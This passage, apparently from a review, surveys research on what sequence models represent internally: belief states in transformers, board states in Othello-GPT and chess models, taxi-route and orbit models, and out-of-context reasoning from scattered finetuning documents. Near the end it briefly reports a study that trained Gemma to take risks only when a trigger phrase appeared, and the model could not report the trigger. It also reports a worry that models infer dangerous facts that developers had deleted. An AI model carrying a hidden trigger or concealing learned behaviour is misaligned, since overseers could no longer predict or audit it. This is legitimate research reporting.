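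After training the network, the researchers ran it on every possible sequence and recorded the activations at its final layer. They then fitted a linear probe to map these activations to the belief states. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal in fine detail. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A map with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to draw a fractal from almost anything, so the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, which kept the target shape but gave each sequence the wrong point. The best map then sent every sequence to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the map on 20% of the data and found a similar error on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the map's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

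Infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same symbols, so the forecast depends on which one the forecaster uses. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent belief states over the smallest one. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) supports this with processes whose most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum or post-quantum states. The networks' activations matched that description better than they matched an ordinary model with limited memory. This result is also evidence against the simpler explanation that a model could predict such data well using only the last few symbols, which *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses as its baseline.

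The Mess3 result has a less obvious weakness. In this process, the probability that the next symbol is A depends on the belief state in a very simple way:

P(next is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 · η_A

where η_A is the current probability of the state whose own symbol is A. The same holds for B and C, so anyone who knows the next-symbol probabilities can work out the whole belief state. The final layer has to determine those probabilities anyway. Mess3 therefore can't show that a network keeps anything beyond what it needs for the next symbol, although nothing guaranteed that a linear map would be enough to read it.

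### Different futures behind the same next symbol

The second process in the paper separates the two possibilities. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Suppose one observer knows that the first bit of a triple was 0, and another knows that it was 1. Both should give 50% to each value of the second bit. But if the second bit is 1, the first observer should be certain that the third will be 1, and the other should be certain that it will be 0. An observer who kept only the next-symbol probabilities would have lost the first bit and couldn't predict the third.

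This process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues found that the network still represented these states differently. The distances between its representations closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

No single layer contained the full shape, and the researchers recovered it only by combining the activations from all the layers. This test is more permissive than the one for Mess3 because the linear map has more inputs. But the result makes sense, because the final layer only has to produce the next symbol. A network can drop other distinctions by then, as long as earlier layers keep them available for later predictions.

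A forecast of what a model will represent should consider facts that help it predict later words in a document, as well as the next one. A fact that doesn't improve the current prediction can lower the loss much later, and the model has to keep track of it in the meantime.

The theory is less definite about how a network will store the information. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the two-bit process perfectly, even though its belief states can't be read with a linear map. Good prediction therefore doesn't require linear belief states, though training tends to produce them.

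### Why belief states should appear at all

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) put belief states into a more general argument. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary that keeps everything relevant in the data. For a model that predicts the next item in a sequence, a summary s is sufficient if

p(next item | whole sequence) = p(next item | s)

A model computes its prediction from its activations, so the activations of a perfect predictor must contain such a summary. The form of the summary depends on how the data are generated. For flips of a coin with an unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. If each sequence comes from one of several fixed sources, like the two kinds of author who differ over "whilst", the summary is the probability of each source. For a hidden Markov model, it is the belief state.

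Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on all three kinds of data. With a four-state hidden Markov model, a linear probe recovered the probabilities of the next hidden state with about 91% accuracy. The probe was only about 60% accurate on a related target, the state that a standard algorithm picks after seeing the entire sequence. Part of that gap is expected, because the second target depends on symbols that the model hasn't seen yet. When the probe used activations from one symbol later, its accuracy on that target rose to 81%.

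They also checked whether the networks were simply memorising their input. On sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve, a probe at the tenth number recovered the curve's mean and spread well. It also recovered the tenth number, but not the first nine with any precision.

In the third setting, each sequence was a set of random points inside one of 784 possible rectangles. Probes identified the rectangle 99.5% of the time when the networks had 50 points and the rectangles' possible edges were evenly spaced, but only 66% of the time with 20 points and uneven spacing. The same theory applied in both cases, so a forecaster also needs to know how hard the inference is.

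We know from this argument which information is enough, but a model may keep more or store it differently. The whole sequence is also a sufficient statistic, as are the next-symbol probabilities alone under the definition above. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition of a belief state, under which the summary must predict the entire future as well as the full history does. That rules out the next-symbol probabilities in the two-bit process, but it still allows a model to keep the whole sequence. To forecast a compact belief state, we must also assume that training favours compact summaries.

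### Several hidden processes at once

Human writing reflects many hidden variables at once, which could make belief states impractically large. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combined states, and representing any probability distribution over them takes 242 dimensions. But if the processes are independent, an observer can track each one separately, using two dimensions for each and ten in total.

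Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, derived both numbers and then tested which one trained networks would match. They ran five such processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single symbols, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations. By this measure, a network that tracked the processes separately would need 10 dimensions, and one that tracked every combination would need 135. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

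The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which made separate tracking inaccurate. If a symbol is very surprising given what the observer knows about one process, it is probably noise, so the observer should also discount what it implies about the other four. This links the observer's beliefs about the processes. Yet at every noise level, the networks settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later used more dimensions and made better predictions, but with 20% noise they stayed close to the simpler ten-dimensional version. A forecast based only on the lowest achievable loss would have been wrong about early training.

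Separate belief states also appear when the processes affect each other. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) linked two processes so that each one's output was the other's input. Linear probes recovered both belief states from the network with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the network's belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence. This moved its predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, so the network was using these representations. The method didn't work on every process they tried.

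Another experiment omitted one process's outputs from the training data. The ideal observer's separate belief states then merged into a joint one that needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The trained networks' representations also grew, from an average of 16 dimensions to 27. Removing data about a hidden variable can therefore make a model's representation more complicated.

### Where the forecast is only approximate

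A Bayesian observer updates after each symbol, and each update depends on the one before. A transformer uses *attention*, which reads the earlier positions in parallel and adds up what it finds. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, calculated what belief updating would look like under that restriction. The network would start from the long-run probabilities of the states and add a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In Mess3, the correction for a symbol n steps back shrinks as

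(1 − 3x)^n

where x is the probability of moving to each other state. These corrections produce a different fractal from the true one. In one-layer transformers, Piotrowski and colleagues found this second fractal in the activations just after attention, and the rest of the layer then bent it into roughly the right shape. The match was close for moderately informative symbols and became worse outside that range.

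The researchers derived the formula after seeing the shrinking weights in trained networks, so a further prediction is better evidence than the formula's fit to those weights. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one attention unit, or *head*, should fail to capture the pattern. One-head networks did represent the shape incompletely and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

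Longer training doesn't make a transformer's belief states exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as in the original experiment, and the error in their belief states kept falling. In one network trained for a hundred times as long, the error eventually rose again and began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't compute the exact belief state, so it may settle on something close. At about 50 million steps, Farrugia-Roberts used this idea to predict that the error would later level off, although the model behind the prediction didn't fit the data quantitatively.

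The type of network matters too. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks that predict random walks on a grid, where each walk must end at a set point after a fixed number of steps. The walker's position and the time elapsed are enough to calculate the probabilities of all later steps. Transformers represented both variables clearly at an early stage, before calculating the next step. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a running memory, predicted equally well but had no separate stage for representing these variables.

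Some networks also fail to learn the process well. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) reports tests in which transformers learned hidden Markov models more slowly and less accurately than recurrent networks, and struggled with some of these models that recurrent networks could learn. A derived belief state is a forecast about a network that has trained successfully, so forecasters need a separate estimate of whether training will succeed.

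### No known process for natural text

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) points out that hidden Markov models with infinitely many states can describe any source of data. The theory therefore applies to human writing in principle, but nobody can calculate the correct belief states because nobody can write down the process that produces the writing. Shai and colleagues also note that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than a model's activations, so a model would have to compress it in a way the theory doesn't yet specify.

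One way around this is to add a known hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model from scratch on the text alone. A linear probe recovered the ideal belief state with an R² of 0.49 and picked the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text had been generated.

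This fit is much weaker than the near-perfect fits on artificial data, and most of it doesn't depend on the ring. A control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Recognising the directions from the words was enough for that. The ring did affect the original model's activations, though. The average activations for the eight directions were arranged partly in a circle, rather like those for the months, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the true order did not fit unusually well.

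In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Google's Gemma-2-9B without knowing what they should be about. He found 13 groups of features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In five groups, the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. None of three random control groups showed this. Only one of the five also scored well when Levinson pushed the model towards particular corners. That group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but the second-person corner was hard to identify even in unmodified text. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and the method discovers hidden variables in a trained model rather than forecasting them.

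Board games are an intermediate case, because the rules are known but there are far too many belief states for a network to store uncompressed. In chess or Othello, the current position determines which moves can follow, so the theory implies that a network trained only on lists of moves should represent the board.

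## Board positions, street maps and orbits, recovered only in part

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this on Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), two years before Shai and colleagues published their work on belief states. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers wrote each game as a list of the squares played and trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square in 20 million games of random legal moves. The lists don't include the colours of the discs, so a person reading one would have to replay the game to know which moves were legal.

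On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained the network without any games that start with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

### Reading and editing the board

Linear probes of Othello-GPT's activations were wrong about the colour of each square at least 20% of the time. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, but more than 25% of the time on an untrained network. To check that Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared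 with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, the colour of each disc. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, and a linear probe can't compute that either-or. Computing colour would also help the network little, because the rules are the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". Someone could have predicted this format from the rules, but there seems to be no published record of anyone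 doing so.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its internal board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this account is incomplete, because in the second half of a game the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

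In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the result to chess by training a model on 16 million games between people. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained network. When Karvonen erased a piece from the model's activations, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 41% before the change.

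Games between people also depend on a hidden variable that random games lack, the players' skill. Weak players choose different moves from strong ones, so estimating their skill should lower the loss. A linear probe on the network's activations could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then shifted the network's activations towards stronger or weaker play while it played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting. Shifting them towards weaker play cut the network's win rate from 70% to 12%. Shifting them towards stronger play barely helped in normal games, but it raised the win rate from 17% to 43% in games that began with 20 random moves. Perhaps the random openings resembled weak play, so the network had been predicting bad moves.

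### Legal turns from an incoherent map

A network can make legal moves nearly all the time without having recovered the whole system behind them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full, and columns are rarely full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

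They proposed two stricter tests based on whole sequences of later moves. In the *compression* test, the model should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. In the *distinction* test, the model should correctly identify how the allowed continuations differ after two histories that lead to different states.

The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One dataset used the shortest route between each pair of points, another varied the route to simulate traffic, and a third used random walks through the streets. The table also shows results when the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one to simulate detours.

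| Training routes | Current intersection read by a probe | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, share of true differences found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detour at 50% of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied for traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
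| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

All three models almost always ranked a legal turn first, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. But that model rarely recovered from a few detours.

The tests are somewhat unfair to the models trained on shortest routes. They count a turn as allowed only if the model gives it a probability above 1%, but a perfect predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way. The detours avoid this problem and show a real weakness. The model had seen little of what to do after a wrong turn, because its training routes contained no wrong turns.

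The model trained on random walks is a better test of whether a transformer can learn the map, but its compression score of 0.50 is hard to interpret because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations failed a pair of histories. If a typical continuation has 25 turns, a mismatch at about one turn in 1,100 would fail half the pairs. The errors don't look random, though. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from this model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

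The same tests gave opposite results for two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and coped with unexpected moves. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, and when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with other legal ones, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move. The championship model was trained on only about 110,000 games, so the difference may come from the amount of data as well as its variety. In the taxi study, variety seems to matter more than amount, because the dataset with varied traffic had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path dataset but gave no better results.

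### Testing how a model extrapolates

Neither probes nor edits show whether a model would rely on a variable when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed a test of this, which they call an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the data allow both. For Othello, the test works as follows:

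1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Finetune a copy of the trained model to predict the label from the list of moves, using 100 examples.
3. Record the model's predictions for lists that were not among the examples.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Nobody can say which label an unseen board should have, so the test measures consistency instead of accuracy. If the model extrapolates from the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction every time. Two lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The two scores are

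respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

and the researchers rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that gave every list the same label would do perfectly on the first score and fail the second.

The main experiment used planetary orbits. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of coordinates, and it predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they will move. The researchers finetuned copies of the model on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The finetuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the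 same state.

They also finetuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the model the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then finetuned it on thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and left out the distance altogether. A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to the correct law all five times.

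One objection is that the orbits may not contain enough information, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does. To address this, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces within each orbit of our solar system, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion should reveal both masses, but the model still didn't recover the law.

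Their results for Othello are less clear. A transformer pretrained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained transformer finetuned on the same examples scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, pretraining had not made the network more likely to use the board. But when the researchers finetuned both networks on larger datasets to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Pretraining had clearly taught the network something reusable about the board. The low scores on the first test may partly reflect its difficulty, because all its positions came from reorderings of the same ten opening moves and the labels were random.

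### Why a model may merge different states

Vafa and colleagues suggested that the models group together boards that allow the same next moves. In random games, the best prediction gives every legal move equal probability. Two boards with the same legal moves therefore have the same best prediction, and confusing them doesn't make the model's prediction of the next move any worse.

When the researchers finetuned a model to output the whole board, it often produced one with some discs wrong but the correct set of legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. All five types of network they tested showed the same pattern.

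The explanation can't be complete, because boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, and networks can distinguish belief states that imply the same next symbol. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) measured both effects in Othello. They divided the squares into those that affected the legal next moves and those that didn't. Probes could read both kinds but read the relevant squares better in every layer, and the gap grew towards the end of the network.

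Rofin and colleagues then traced the cause through training. A network's computation at one position in a sequence can improve its next prediction or later ones. The network also uses the same parameters at every position, so what it learns for one position also appears at others. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the researchers found no detectable contribution from the next prediction, but later predictions and shared parameters did contribute. The network therefore still learns these squares, but less reliably.

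A transformer also has less need to keep an exact state than a network that carries a running memory. Suppose a walker moves at random along a line of five positions. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow a step in either direction, so the possible next moves depend only on whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle. A network with a running memory has to store more than this. If its memory records only that the walker is in the middle, it can't determine whether a step left will reach the end. A transformer can reread the entire history at each step and recalculate whatever the next move requires. This may be why the transformer did worse than the networks with a running memory when Vafa and colleagues applied their test to such walks.

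Rereading the history also allows shortcuts. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) describes research on small language models that learned other methods for working out the final order of some shuffled digits. One method was to combine neighbouring instructions, then combine the results, and so on, which takes only about six rounds for sixty instructions. Another method first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which narrows the options, and then combined the instructions in a similar way. Models that relied on this second method did worse on long sequences. Both methods can give the correct final order without the model going through the intermediate orders in turn, so it would be a mistake to forecast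 from a correct answer that the model works them out.

### Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) replies directly to the orbit result, arguing that the format of the data was partly responsible. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. A linear probe on its token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate forces.

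Liu and colleagues trained transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, with noise added to stabilize the predictions, and varied how many past positions the model received. Newton's law relates force to acceleration, so with short time steps the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one. When the model received only two positions, linear probes recovered the forces with an R² of 0.999. When it received 100, the R² for forces fell to about 0.9, but the probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. That model seems to have predicted positions as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

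The model that saw 100 positions also predicted the orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. The structure it had found therefore suited its task better than forces did. However, the experiment was simpler than the original, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass and the model didn't have to infer that mass. Liu and colleagues also tested for forces with probes rather than by finetuning the model on a new task.

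Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, also found evidence that models can recover hidden states. They trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training data included the grid before and after each program, but never in between. To separate what the model had learned from what the probe had learned, they compared probes for the true intermediate grids with probes for the grids that altered commands would have produced. They concluded that the model represented the true intermediate grids, even for sequences of commands it had not seen.

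### What to predict instead

It is safer to forecast that a model will learn the coarsest structure that suffices for its training task than that it will learn the true structure. A forecaster can list the distinctions that change the best prediction somewhere in the training data and estimate how often each one does so. The colours of the discs matter in nearly every Othello position, so a network trained on the game should represent them. A taxi model trained on shortest routes rarely needs information about streets that lead away from the destination, so it should represent those streets poorly.

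The task includes predicting later tokens as well as the next one, across all the kinds of data in the training set. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on games whose rules differ, so that the same list of moves can lead to two different boards. The networks seemed to use a single shared representation to predict moves under both sets of rules, so a forecaster who expected a separate board representation for each game would have been wrong.

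The rule doesn't always identify a single structure. A model can predict an orbit using either ellipses or forces, and the number of positions it could see determined which it represented more accurately. Liu and colleagues could predict the effect of a short history because they knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. Most of the other explanations came after the results. For example, Vafa and colleagues had already seen the scores when they proposed, as an explanation for them, that models merge boards with the same legal moves.

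A forecast also has to cover what the model will use the structure for. Othello-GPT's internal board is accurate enough to control its moves, but the network may not extrapolate from that board when it learns a new task from 100 examples. All these models also had the relevant moves or positions in their context when they made a prediction, which is not the case in out-of-context reasoning.

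## Functions and places inferred from scattered training documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do out-of-context reasoning when the evidence is scattered across thousands of finetuning documents. They worried that a model might work out a dangerous fact from such hints even after a developer had deleted every explicit statement of it.

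In each of their experiments, a hidden value z shapes both the training documents d and the test questions q:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

q ~ φ_E(z)

The process φ_T generates documents that each contain a little evidence about the hidden variable z. A second process, φ_E, generates questions that look quite different from the documents and that a model can answer well only if it has learned z. Success on these questions is called *inductive* out-of-context reasoning because the model has to combine many observations.

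### Finding Paris from distances

In one experiment, the hidden value was the identity of "City 50337", which was Paris. Each document gave the city's distance or compass direction from a known city at least 2,000 km away, such as 11,800 km from Santiago. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result. They hid São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos in the same way, with about 5,000 documents for each city.

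One document says very little. On a globe of radius R, the points at distance d from Santiago form a circle of length

2πR · sin(d/R)

which is about 38,000 km for these numbers, or nearly the length of the equator. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third decides between them. The random errors blur the circles but average out over hundreds of documents, so the data do identify the location. They say nothing about France or its food, which the model can know only from pretraining.

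After finetuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time, on average. When the researchers asked about a common food in the city and offered five dishes, four from nearby countries, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%. For Paris, one set of options included boeuf bourguignon and beef Wellington. The model's average error on distances to new faraway cities was 283 km, but it did worse on cities within 2,000 km, probably because its training included no short distances.

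The researchers chose famous cities because others didn't work. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to other places in Turkey. Yet the models could tell Paris from London, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. This seems to be because pretraining makes Istanbul a much more likely answer than Ankara, while Paris and London are both likely.

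### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks used hidden values with no connection to geography.

| Task | Hidden value | Content of each document | Documents | What GPT-3.5 could state afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | Identities of 5 cities | Distance or direction from a known city | 25,225 | The city's name, 56% of the time |
| Coins | Chance of heads for 4 coins | Result of one flip | 6,000 | Which way a coin was biased, but not whether it was biased |
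| Functions | 19 arithmetic functions with random names | An input and the resulting output | 96,000 | Python definitions of most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Which 2 of 5 unnamed functions were in use | Three inputs and outputs from one of them | 6,000 | The right pair, somewhat more often than the baseline |
| Parity | Values (0 or 1) of 8 variables | Whether the sum of 4 to 6 variables is odd or even | 32,000 | The values, with an average probability of 80% |

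A model that answers "Paris" to every question about an unknown city will sometimes be right. As a baseline for most questions, the researchers therefore measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different hidden value. With 19 functions, a model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would score 1 in 19. For some multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the model's score before finetuning. Finetuned models beat the baselines on all five tasks, though often not by much.

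A small detail in the training documents can decide whether a variable is identifiable. In the parity task, if every document had used an even number of variables, swapping all the 0s and 1s would have left each sum odd or even as before, so no model could have learned the values. The documents that used five variables removed this ambiguity.

The coin task needed the most averaging. To tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, and be right nine times out of ten, an observer needs n flips, where approximately

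0.1 = 1.28 · (√(0.7 · 0.3) + √(0.8 · 0.2)) / √n

This gives about 121, and the researchers' exact calculation gave 122. The training data included 1,500 flips of each coin. When asked to choose, the models all answered 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favored that answer more strongly. That difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly. For reasons the researchers don't know, the models also learned exaggerated odds in training, predicting heads about 97% of the time for the 80% coin.

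Accuracy on single functions varied erratically from one function to another. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined x + 5 correctly, often giving x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate run with larger numbers, it did well even on x + 883. Functions that both multiplied and added, such as 3x + 2, were harder. The models were least reliable on the mixture task, probably because the functions had no names that the models could attach their knowledge to. They predicted the outputs almost perfectly but often failed to identify the two functions that produced them.

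GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tested both. On three of these it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there was in applying what it had learned. But larger models weren't always better. Of two Llama 3 models trained on the parity task, the smaller was better at stating the variables' values, while the larger was better at using them in some kinds of program.

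The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of finetuning it. This worked worse on every task, and failed completely for locations, coins and parity. The comparison was rather unfair to prompting, because the model couldn't reason step by step and the researchers had chosen the tasks to suit finetuning. But it suggests that the finetuned models had worked out the answer gradually during training, rather than recalling a few documents and solving the problem when asked.

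### Linking a new name to an old concept

When the researchers posted these results online, some readers argued that the results were unsurprising. They reasoned that a language model can already discuss the function x − 176 if someone mentions it, so it must have some way to represent it. In their view, each training example slightly strengthens the link between the new name and that representation. Once the link is strong, the model can define the function or invert it using abilities from pretraining.

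A rough calculation shows how small changes from many documents could have this effect. Suppose each document moves the model slightly towards the right concept and ten times as far in an unrelated direction, which differs from document to document. After n documents, the useful parts add up to n/10, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel and add up to about √n. The two are equal after 100 documents, and after 5,000 the useful part is about seven times as large.

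One of the researchers replied that models learned to predict the training data far more reliably than they learned to put the hidden value into words. He compared the two skills across models and functions, using inputs outside the training range, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model predicted 1.75x correctly for 82% of such inputs, but when asked to define the function, it gave answers such as 2x and 3.5x.

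The readers' account explains how a model could output a value that no document contains, but not why models so often fail to do this. One of the readers admitted that he would not have predicted the result.

### Finetuning as a fixed direction

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and their internals were never open to outsiders. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated two of the tasks on a newer open model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of finetuning that leaves the original weights W alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, alongside them. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

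h = Wx + BAx

The newer model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning about functions or locations when the researchers adapted all its layers. When they adapted a single well-chosen layer, it could identify functions well and locations to some extent, perhaps because this made it harder to memorise the examples. A forecast about a model and a dataset can therefore fail because of a technical choice in the finetuning.

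They then looked at what the adapted layer added to the activations. The matrices were large enough to add up to 64 independent directions, but the additions for different tokens nearly all lay along one line, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In effect, finetuning had learned

h ≈ Wx + c · v

where v is a fixed direction, known as a *steering vector*, and c is its strength. To check this, the researchers trained such a vector from scratch, with no other change to the model. For functions and locations, they added it only at the code name. It produced out-of-context reasoning as well as LoRA did, or better.

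Their hypothesis is close to the readers' argument. They propose that the model already has a representation of the concept, which many of its other abilities use, and that finetuning finds a direction that activates it. In one example that fits this hypothesis, a model was trained to choose safe options over risky ones, without labels for either, and the direction added by finetuning was closest to words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the analysis to other cases in which models describe their own learned behaviour.

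If the hypothesis is right, a variable should be easy to infer when amplifying one existing concept would improve the model's predictions on most of the training documents, and hard to infer when the model needs a new concept or a new kind of calculation. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) relies on a similar assumption, that a steering vector can only amplify what a network already contains. In its mathematics experiments, steering vectors improved results nearly as much as full finetuning in most cases.

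But the direction is hard to predict. If the hidden place is London, the obvious candidate is the activation for "London" minus the activation for the code name, and adding this does work in early layers. Yet the vectors that Wang and colleagues trained pointed in quite different directions from the obvious ones. They also differed from each other when training started from different random values, so many directions apparently lead to the same behaviour.

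A fixed vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the situation. The researchers trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared, and adding the same vector every time was enough to produce this behaviour almost perfectly. However, neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

### False rules are learnable too

Models infer something more easily when they already have a concept for it, but they can also infer rules that contradict what they know. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five open models on facts about fictional people. A rule linked where people lived to the language they spoke, such as that people in Paris speak French, but only 20% of the people had a document giving their language. The researchers then tested the models on the languages of the rest.

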